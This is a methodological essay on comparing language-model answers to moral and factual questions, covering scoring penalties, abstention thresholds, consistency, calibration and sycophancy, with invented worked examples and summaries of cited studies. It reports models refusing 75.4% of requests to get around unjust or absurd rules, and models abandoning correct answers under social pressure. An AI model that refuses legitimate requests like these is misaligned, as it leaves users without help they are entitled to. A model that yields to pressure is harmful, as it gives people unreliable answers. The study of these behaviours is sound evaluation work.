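Someone who gets bad advice about selling a laptop might lose $100 or an uncle's goodwill, but bad advice about a drug dose can kill. An investigator who compared the two would confuse the effect of subject with the effect of stakes, meaning how much worse the outcome is after a wrong answer than after a right answer or none. People use the word "stakes" for three things, and moral and factual question sets can differ in each.

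### Three things called stakes

The most visible stakes are the harms described in the question. Moral dilemmas often involve death or betrayal, as when a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die, while a typical factual question asks in which years Santa Anna was vice president. But a model's wrong answer to a benchmark dilemma doesn't cause the harm the dilemma describes.

The second is the harm to a user who acts on a wrong answer, which can be serious even when the question sounds dull. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, gives the example of a lift's capacity limit, which is worse to invent than the expansion of an acronym.

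The third is the scoring rule's penalty for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer there is penalized no more than "I don't know", so an unsure model scores best by always guessing. Studies of moral judgement may treat missing answers differently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, left refusals unscored.

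| Kind of stakes | Typical moral set | Typical factual set | How to equalise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm described in the question | Often death, injury or betrayal | Often none | Write both questions about the same case |
| Cost to a user who acts on a wrong answer | From a family quarrel to treatment against a patient's will | From a lost quiz to an overdose | Have people rate the harm of each possible error, then pair items with similar ratings |
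| Penalty in the scoring rule | Some studies drop refusals | Usually the same score for errors and abstentions | Apply one rule to both sets and state it in the prompt |

### Two questions about one patient

A woman in hospital has a serious infection. The factual question is what dose of an antibiotic suits someone of her weight and kidney function. The moral question is whether the staff may hide the drug in her food, given that she refused it yesterday while thinking clearly. In both questions, the same person faces the same danger.

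Each question also allows two kinds of error. Too low a dose leaves the infection untreated, and too high a dose may damage her kidneys. If the system wrongly permits the deception, the staff treat her against her will, and if it wrongly forbids the deception, she goes without a drug she needs. The investigator can ask patients and clinicians to rate all four outcomes on one scale and keep the pair of questions only if the ratings are close. However, weighing forced treatment against kidney damage is itself a moral judgement, so the match depends on the raters' values.

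The investigator can test whether the described harm affects the answers by adding a second version of the case with a mild infection. If the system makes more mistakes on both the moral and the factual question when the infection is serious, the described danger is probably interfering with its answers. The investigator has to check the answer key for each version, because changing the severity can change the right dose and might also change what the staff are permitted to do.

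Kalai and colleagues think the ideal scoring penalty might reflect such real harms, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose choosing a penalty, even an arbitrary one, and stating it in the prompt.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention scores 0. If the system's answer has probability *p* of being right, then

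expected score from answering = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so answering pays only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. When there is no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess.

The formula assumes no penalty for abstaining, but the woman's doctor has to do something today, and without an answer he may have to guess. If abstaining loses *b* points, answering gives a higher expected score when *p* > (*c* − *b*) / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 9 and *b* = 4, the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. A fair comparison therefore needs the same penalties for abstaining and for wrong answers in both sets.

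### How the scoring rule can reverse the result

A hypothetical system answers 95% of factual questions and gets 88% of those right. It answers only 60% of moral questions but gets 90% of those right. On 100 questions of each kind, it would average 83.6 right and 11.4 wrong answers on the factual questions, and 54 right and 6 wrong on the moral ones.

| Scoring rule | Factual | Moral |
|---|---|---|
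| Abstentions count as wrong | 83.6% | 54% |
| Answered questions only | 88% | 90% |
| Points per question, *c* = 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Points per question, *c* = 9 | −0.19 | 0 |

The factual score is higher when the penalty for an error is less than about 5.5 points, and the moral score is higher when the penalty is greater. At *c* = 9, the system would score higher by answering no factual questions.

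Someone who combines existing benchmarks may score abstentions differently in each set without noticing. Counting factual abstentions as wrong but dropping moral ones would give 83.6% on factual questions and 90% on moral ones, making the system look more reliable on moral questions.

Comparing 88% with 90% is still unfair, because the system chose which questions to answer and may have skipped the hardest moral ones. If it had to answer everything, its moral accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and its factual accuracy from 83.6% to 88.6%. The investigator can narrow these ranges by running each set twice, once allowing the system to abstain and once instructing it to always answer.

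The *Nature* paper gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.08 points. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first run came from declining to answer. Declining was mostly justified, since answering another 62% of the questions raised its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points.

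### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating the same penalty for a wrong answer with both sets of questions would equalise the stakes only if models adjusted their answers to the penalty, and in several experiments they hardly did. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Neither the models' abstention rates nor their stated confidence changed much, although a penalty of 100 points means that they should answer only when they are at least 99% sure.

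*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same with 11 models on mathematics, science and medical exam questions. With penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

But the four models in the *Nature* paper (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. They still didn't abstain enough, and at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers. The type of question may explain part of the difference between these results, because a model may be better at detecting when it can't recall an obscure date than when it has made a mistake in a calculation.

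The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. If an investigator included such a line only with the moral questions, the models could appear extremely cautious about morality just because of the prompt's wording.

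An investigator can instead ask the model for its confidence and discard every answer below the threshold. Wang and colleagues list ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, and this method improved all of them. All ten scores were still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another set. At a threshold of 75%, this method also scored worse than always abstaining. If an adjustment can fail when carried from one set of trivia to another, an investigator shouldn't assume that one fitted to factual questions will work for moral ones.

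Training has a clearer effect than prompting. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, raising the penalty for errors from 0 to 10 cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%. With the higher penalty, the model abstained on 34% of the problems. A developer could train a model to decline moral questions and attempt every factual one. This would produce a large difference in abstention without any difference in what the model knows.

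None of these experiments included moral questions, so they don't show whether a stated penalty would make a model more careful about those.

### A high-stakes moral choice

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied a medical choice in which the described harm is great. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. The researchers asked 12 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning, how responsible that patient was for the behaviour and who should get the kidney. On a five-point scale, the models rated responsibility at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models generally preferred to choose at random.

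An investigator should probably count choosing at random as an answer rather than an evasion. It was one of the three options offered, and the models' responses also described allocating the kidney on the basis of the patient's behaviour as unfair. Extended reasoning, if anything, made the models choose it more often. The majority view of the human participants doesn't settle whether it is the right answer.

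The models responded similarly whether the scarce treatment was for lung cancer or was a hip replacement. Since delaying a hip replacement is much less likely to be fatal than delaying cancer treatment, this is some evidence that the size of the described harm made little difference to their choice. The evidence is weak because the cases also differ in how strongly smoking contributes to the illness. The prompts didn't specify the consequences of a mistake, and the study had no matched factual questions. An investigator could add a factual question about the same patients, such as which of them is more likely to survive the operation.

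### How often models decline or hedge

Published refusal rates on moral questions range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested nine models for demographic bias. When asked yes/no questions directly, most of the models abstained less than 1% of the time, but Gemma 2 9B, a small older model, abstained 99.2% of the time. When Gemma had to choose between two actions, it abstained 12.4% of the time.

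*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) allows a partial comparison between domains. When the prompt didn't insist on an answer, five older open models refused between 40% and 74% of requests to judge whether something was offensive. They refused less often when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the models were more reluctant to make value judgements, but the offensive material itself may have triggered some refusals. The study also gave models personas, which can affect how often they refuse.

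Some apparent refusals are failures to follow the required format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* flagged 4.3% of trials on 20 moral dilemmas as refusals, most of them on two veterinary cases. Of the 121 flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 discussed the dilemma but declined to answer a moral question on a numerical scale. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) also reports that many refusals were formatting problems, and that small changes to the prompt could noticeably change the response rate.

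A model can refuse a request without being unsure what is right. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. A model that refuses to help someone break a rule might still say, if asked, that breaking it is permissible.

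Hedging needs to be counted separately from refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the refusals it coded from 16 models, so a count of refusals alone would miss models that discuss a question at length without reaching a verdict. GPT-5.5 did this in almost a third of the trial answers that Yakura and colleagues collected.

Counting hedging words can also mislead. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) checked 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" in models' moral explanations and found that none expressed uncertainty. "Your reaction is reasonable" is a verdict, which becomes a hedge if "is" is changed to "seems". If an investigator counts both versions as hedging, the moral answers will look less certain than they are.

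The investigator should sort the replies to the moral and factual questions into verdicts, hedges without a verdict, refusals and format failures, and repeat the question after a format failure. A conditional reply, such as "wrong unless she is in danger", counts as a verdict if the question specifies whether she is in danger.

Two systems with the same abstention rate may require different levels of confidence before they answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold by fitting a curve to a model's confidence and its decisions to abstain, then finding the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If the threshold were 60% for factual questions and 85% for moral ones, the model would be applying a stricter standard to moral questions. The comparison is valid only if the confidence scores mean the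 same thing in both domains.

### When hedging is the right answer

On a disputed question such as assisted suicide, the best reply may be to explain the disagreement without taking a side. A scoring rule that gives this reply no credit but rewards a lucky guess seems to penalise good judgement.

The threshold formula partly supports this objection. Suppose that informed people divide 60 to 40 on a question with a single right answer, and that the system has no better evidence than that division. If it treats the division as a probability, the majority answer has a 60% chance of being right, and giving it has a positive expected score only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 points. If the penalty is higher, the system should abstain. But an abstention scores 0 even if the system describes the debate well.

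A moral benchmark should not credit hedging on every question. *RefusalBench* (2025) counts refusal as correct when a model is asked "Is lying always wrong?" about a text that mentions only an inaccuracy in a report. This makes sense because the benchmark tests whether models base their answers on the supplied text. In a moral benchmark, the same scoring would reward evasion, since most people would say that it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

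A good explanation of a disputed question can earn credit under the separate score for describing disagreement. The penalty score then excludes disputed questions unless their answer key accepts several answers. The investigator should decide which questions are disputed before any system answers them. On settled questions, a hedge counts as an abstention.

Leaving out disputed questions can change the comparison considerably. In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 100 moral questions were disputed and the system declined all of them. It answered 54 of the 70 settled questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and abstained on 10. At *c* = 1 its moral score rises from 0.48 to 0.69, close to the factual 0.72. The factual set needs the same filter, which would remove questions such as whether fish feel pain.

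## Comparing consistency and confidence

An investigator can measure consistency without an answer key, by asking the same question in different ways and counting how often the verdict changes.

That count also limits how accurate the system can be. Suppose an investigator asks yes/no questions in two wordings each, and the verdict changes on a share *f* of them. If every question has a right answer, exactly one of the two verdicts is right whenever they differ. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If *s* is the share of unchanged verdicts that are right, then

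average accuracy = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*s*.

Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, a system that changes 10% of its verdicts could be right anywhere from 5% to 95% of the time, and one that never changes its verdicts could be right anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral responses into formal logic and counts the pairs that conflict. In one case, about a remorseful employee whose repeated violations warrant dismissal, one response required exploring alternatives before deciding, which was inconsistent with another response. Factual answers can conflict in the same way, such as when a system answers that water boils at lower temperatures at higher altitudes but gives a higher boiling point for the summit of Everest than for the summit of Mont Blanc.

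### Making the same changes to both sets

A moral result reveals nothing about a difference between domains unless the investigator also changes the factual questions in the same ways.

| Change | Factual question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask again | Ask again |
| Wording | "Does water boil at about 84 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc?" becomes "Is 84 °C roughly the boiling point of water on top of Mont Blanc?" | "Is it wrong for a father to read his daughter's messages in secret?" becomes "Does a father act wrongly if he secretly reads his daughter's messages?" |
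| Order and labels | "A: 84 °C, B: 94 °C" becomes "A: 94 °C, B: 84 °C" | "A: wrong, B: permissible" becomes "A: permissible, B: wrong" |
| Irrelevant detail | The climber's jacket is red | The daughter's jacket is red |

The first row matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some verdicts change when the same question is repeated. The investigator needs to know how many change this way before attributing any change to a new wording.

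A detail that is irrelevant in the set of moral questions may be relevant in the factual set, or the reverse. Moving a family quarrel to another town on a rainy day rarely changes who was at fault, but location and weather both affect the temperature at which water boils, because they affect air pressure. Questions in both sets also need the same number of answer options, because an answer can change in more ways when there are five options than when there are two.

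### Certainty and consistency

A system's answers can vary when the same wording is repeated or when the wording changes. Shi and Scherrer (2024) measure the two separately in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR AI. They ask models to choose A or B, to repeat the preferred action word for word, or to say yes or no when asked if they prefer one action over the other. Each question form is used with the actions in both orders, which makes six templates. Certainty is how reliably a model picks the same action within one template, and consistency is how well its choices agree across templates.

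Suppose four systems answer the question about the father ten times in each order.

| System | Chooses "wrong" when it comes first | Chooses "wrong" when it comes second | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 times | 10 times | A settled verdict |
| X | 5 times | 5 times | No strong preference |
| Y | 10 times | 0 times | Always picks the first option |
| Z | 7 times | 3 times | Unclear, with some pull towards the first option |

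Systems X, Y and Z all choose "wrong" in half of their answers, so their averages over both orders are the same. X is uncertain but consistent, while Y is perfectly certain and completely inconsistent.

Shi and Scherrer treat high consistency as a sign that a model understands the question however it is worded. That goes a little far, because all six templates contain the same description of the case, so a model that only reacts to the word "secretly" would also look consistent. Their survey dates from May 2023 and covers models that hardly anyone still uses, but the templates remain useful.

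### What changes moral verdicts

Changing the order of the options can have a large effect on a model's answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models choose between moral principles, ranked the principles by those choices, and then repeated the choices with the options reversed. In 26 of 30 sets (87%), the new order produced a different ranking or an incoherent one. One changed choice is enough to alter a ranking, so the share of single choices that changed could be much lower. For example, if each ranking rested on six independent choices, a 29% chance of change per choice would alter about 87% of rankings.

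Recent models seem less sensitive to rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of the scenario in at least nine of the ten pairs. But with only ten pairs, any one model's true consistency rate could be about 20 percentage points from the measured rate.

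The largest of these studies, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model rewrote the posts, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

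| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Retelling in the first or third person, without the forum's vocabulary | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which precedes the conversation | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions and inferring a verdict from the reply | 55.0% |

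Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits made little difference beyond chance, but their figure for chance is too high for this comparison. It counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas they counted an edit as changing the verdict only if one new run differed from the majority of those three. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Three runs then disagree in about 14% of cases, but a new run differs from the majority in only about 6%. So the edits probably did change some verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after the edits, which is above its 3.9% figure for chance even without correcting that figure.

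They attribute the much larger effect of retelling to narrative perspective. But retelling the posts in the first person, which is how people originally write them, still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person. Most of the effect must therefore come from something else, perhaps the loss of the forum's vocabulary or the different instructions that accompanied each format. The 55% for replies without instructions is also hard to interpret, because two people who classified 100 such replies agreed on only 66% of them.

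Only 58% of the verdict changes caused by rewritten posts reversed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest were between verdicts such as "the narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault". An investigator who compares moral verdicts with true/false answers should count only the reversals. Verdicts on borderline cases were also much less stable. When a model's original verdict was that nobody was at fault, it changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the original verdict was that the other party was at fault. A moral question set with more borderline cases than the factual set would look less consistent for that reason alone.

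In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories in front of moral questions instead of rewording the questions. In an unpleasant story, a drunk man at a railway station grabs your sleeve, and in a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. The table gives the average probability that a model chose the action that follows a moral rule in cases where the better action was obvious.

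| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

The abstract reports shifts of "over 30%", but only Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, shifted that much. More than two thirds of its drop also occurred with neutral stories, so most of it came from the extra text rather than its unpleasantness. GPT-4.1 barely changed here, but it was less stable on short questions about whether everyday acts are wrong. Neutral stories raised its average probability of answering "It's wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%, while unpleasant ones raised it only to 32.8%. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

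Shaw and colleagues, van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and Shi and Scherrer did not run the same tests on factual questions, so their results show that moral verdicts can be unstable, but not that they are less stable than factual ones. If small edits like those made to the forum posts also changed 7.5% of factual answers, the instability would have little to do with morality. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) applies the same changes to moral and factual questions, but those changes exert social pressure, so it doesn't measure consistency under neutral rewording.

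### Changes that may justify a new verdict

A system that never changed its verdict would pass all these tests, even if it ignored facts that matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) therefore adds context that might matter. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The variations mention the further crimes his death would prevent, describe the hostages' screams, or replace the hostages with "your family".

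Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were 8 points for the consequences, 11 for the emotional detail and 12 for the family tie.

Whether a verdict should change when the case involves one's own family is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks morality requires impartiality would call the change an error, while someone who believes in special duties to relatives would expect it. In the corresponding factual case, we know from physics that altitude changes the boiling point. An investigator should therefore leave moral variations like this out of the consistency score unless nearly everyone agrees on how they should affect the verdict.

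### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is expected calibration error (ECE). The investigator sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights it by the group's size:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

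Here is an invented example with 100 questions in each set.

| Stated confidence | Answers per set | Factual answers right | Moral answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 16 (80%) |
| 80% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The factual ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 points, and the moral ECE is 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 points. Accuracy is 80% and average confidence is 83.5% in both sets, so an investigator who compared only the averages would miss the difference. On the moral questions, the user cannot use the system's confidence to judge which answers to trust.

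A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that a system's confidence is useful. A system that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are doubtful. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, distinguish calibration, as measured by ECE, from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and programming. After adjusting for overall differences in performance, they found that when one model was confident about a question and another was not, the difference barely helped predict which would do better. The models' confidence mostly followed a shared estimate of how hard each question was. The study did not include moral questions, so it remains open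 whether models share a similar estimate of how hard those are.

The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the invented example, it is 0.144 for the factual answers and 0.179 for the moral ones. Stating 80% every time would have scored 0.160, so the varying confidence made the moral score worse. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to test 15 models on mathematics, spatial reasoning and other non-moral subjects. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

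Calibration varies so much among factual questions that the choice of factual set can determine whether a system looks better calibrated on moral or factual questions. On *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, ECE was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A moral ECE of 20 points would look very good compared with these figures but poor compared with those for easy school questions.

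The size of the sets matters too, because ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as errors. In a group of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone produces an average difference of about 7 points between observed and true accuracy. The investigator should therefore use sets of equal size and the same groups for both sets.

### What confidence should match on a disputed question

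Suppose 60% of people think a child should refuse to help a terminally ill mother die, and 40% think the child should help. If a system recommends refusing, how confident should it be?

If 60% of people would answer "refuse" to a moral question, an AI system's confidence in that answer could be expected to equal its chance of agreeing with the answer key. That chance depends on how the investigator made the key. If the key is the majority vote of three randomly chosen people, "refuse" wins about 65% of the time, and with 101 people it wins about 98%. So a system calibrated to a large poll should be almost certain of "refuse", even though the question divides the public. Its confidence could instead be expected to equal the share of people who agree, which is 60% however many people the investigator asks.

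Matching confidence to public opinion, the second target, differs from calibration in the factual sense, though it seems to suit disputed moral questions. A system shouldn't be only 60% sure of a drug interaction because 60% of people know about it. It is better to measure calibration against the answer key on settled questions in both sets, and to report separately how closely the system's confidence follows public opinion.

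Sauter and Schirmer took the second approach for 20 of their dilemmas. They asked each model about each dilemma 60 times, ten times with each of the six templates, and called the share of rule-breaking choices the marginal action likelihood. For humans, they used the share of survey participants who chose to break the rule. They then calculated the boundary mass, the proportion of dilemmas in which that share is close to 50%. The human share was between 30% and 70% in 60% of the dilemmas. The shares for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models were in that range in at most 20% of the dilemmas.

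They also calculated cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to an action that many people chose. If *h* is the share of people who would break the rule and *m* the model's share, then

cross-entropy = −*h* ln *m* − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *m*).

Lower scores are better. When people split 60 to 40, a model that splits the same way scores 0.67. One that chooses the majority's action 95% of the time scores 1.23, and one that chooses the minority's action 95% of the time scores 1.82. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.44 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.66, while Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, averaged 0.76. But a model that tossed a coin on every dilemma would score 0.69, better than all 22 models. So a model can score well by being indecisive, and a good score doesn't show that it knows where people disagree.

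Sauter and Schirmer's comparison doesn't establish their claim that the Claude 4.5 and GPT models are overconfident. The human figure measures disagreement between people, while the model figure measures variation between one model's answers. A group can split 60 to 40 even if every member is certain and would give the same answer every time. The same objection applies to an earlier experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, in which models had almost fixed preferences in driverless-car dilemmas where human responses were more evenly spread. To find out whether models are firmer in their answers than individual people, researchers would have to put the same dilemmas to the same people repeatedly, or ask them how sure they are.

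### One measure of confidence for both sets

The studies also measured confidence in different ways. Shaw and colleagues used token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words or parts of words. Sauter and Schirmer used repeated sampling, and *MSQA* used the confidence that models reported. These methods can give very different results for the same question. Suppose a model reasons about the father ten times and concludes seven times that he acts wrongly. Repeated sampling then gives a confidence of 70%. But in each run, the model may assign a token probability of nearly 100% to the matching answer once its reasoning has reached a conclusion. If asked how sure it is, it may report 85%.

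If an investigator used token probabilities for the moral set and stated confidence for the factual set, the difference in method alone could make the model look more confident about morality. Stated confidence is the most relevant measure for a user who will read it. Repeated sampling shows how likely a user is to get a different verdict by asking again, and also works with models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

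Sampling results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. A model that gives one of two single-word answers 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 would give it about 89% of the time at 0.4. Sauter and Schirmer used a temperature of 1, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, so their figures for how much models' answers vary aren't directly comparable.

The baseline for chance can also be set too low. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* repeated each of its questions about patients ten times, and a model's most common answer typically made up 63% to 84% of its replies, depending on the question. The paper compares this with a baseline of 20% for random choices on a five-point scale. In ten random choices among five options, however, the most common option appears nearly four times on average, so the baseline should be about 38%. The models were still much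 more consistent than chance, but by less than the published baseline suggests.

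## Comparing how answers change under social pressure

People who dislike an AI system's answer often say so, and may add that experts or most other people disagree with it. Researchers call a system's tendency to go along with such views sycophancy. A good system resists this pressure but still accepts corrections, so a test has to measure both.

### One experiment with both kinds of question

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan used the same design to compare factual and moral questions. They gave nine language models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones. Half the factual questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and half from the humanities and social science parts of MMLU. The moral questions came from ETHICS, with 500 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice and virtue. They turned every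 question into a choice between options A and B, with each letter correct half the time.

Each model first answered each question without pressure. It then saw the question again with a nudge, a note that endorsed one option without giving a reason. Authority nudges cited experts, and majority nudges cited other respondents. Both came in three strengths and pointed either towards the answer in the key or away from it. The models also worked under three sets of instructions, which made 36 versions of each question and 972,000 responses in all.

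Kim and Flanigan calculated three figures:

- The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that a model abandons when a nudge endorses the wrong option.
- The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when a nudge endorses the right option.
- Compliance asymmetry is *A* = BCR / HCR.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Misleading nudges make it abandon 8 of those 80 answers, so its HCR is 10%. Helpful nudges make it correct 6 of the other 20, so its BCR is 30% and *A* is 3. An *A* of 1 would mean it gave up right and wrong answers at the same rate.

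The table shows the results for the strongest nudges and ordinary instructions.

| Model | Factual: right before nudge | Factual: HCR | Factual: *A* | Moral: right before nudge | Moral: HCR | Moral: *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 6.4% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6% | 8.3% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 10.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 33.4% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 0.92 |
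| Mistral 24B | 74.3% | 25.1% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8% | 26.6% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.2% | 29.3% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 47.1% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 38.2% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 42.4% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 67.9% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 1.11 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 31.8% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

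Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. They also write that moral HCR exceeds factual HCR in all nine models, but their table shows two exceptions, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The difference in *A* is less certain than the averages suggest. A mean of ratios gives a lot of weight to models with a very low HCR, such as GPT-4o. Dividing the mean BCR by the mean HCR instead gives 1.26 for factual questions and 0.99 for moral ones. The difference between the domains is only just significant (*p* = 0.049) on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would give about 0.10.

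A high *A* doesn't mean a model accepts correction readily, either. GPT-4o has the highest factual *A*, yet it corrected only 20.9% of its wrong factual answers when nudged toward the right answer, compared with 54.5% for Mistral 24B.

### Reasoning first, or judging independently

The second set of instructions had models write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering and told them to ignore irrelevant social noise. The models became easier to sway. Moral HCR rose from 37.1% to 50.7% and moral BCR from 36.8% to 51.0%, so *A* stayed near 1. Factual HCR also rose, to 47.4%, and factual *A* fell from 1.58 to 1.18.

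Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that step-by-step reasoning usually made six models less sycophantic. When a question came with an authority's wrong suggestion, GPT-3.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers if it replied directly and 44% if it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, yielded more after reasoning. Kim and Flanigan also found that reasoning made GPT-4o yield more to expert nudges on moral questions. It abandoned 10% of its right answers with no reasoning and 32% after brief reasoning. The brevity of that reasoning probably doesn't explain the conflict with Feng and Chen's overall result, because the figure rose to 56% when GPT-4o reasoned at length.

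The third set of instructions told models to judge independently and not to conform to outside consensus unless the evidence supported it. This cut moral HCR to 16.3% and moral BCR to 17.2%, so the models followed fewer misleading nudges but also fewer helpful ones. Mean moral *A* was above 1, at 1.18, only because of Llama 3.2 1B, which yielded to 0.4% of misleading nudges and 1.1% of helpful ones. The other eight models averaged 0.98. Factual *A* rose to 1.95.

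*SWAY* (2026), which tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates, reports that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more sycophantic.

### Why accuracy at chance level gives an *A* of 1

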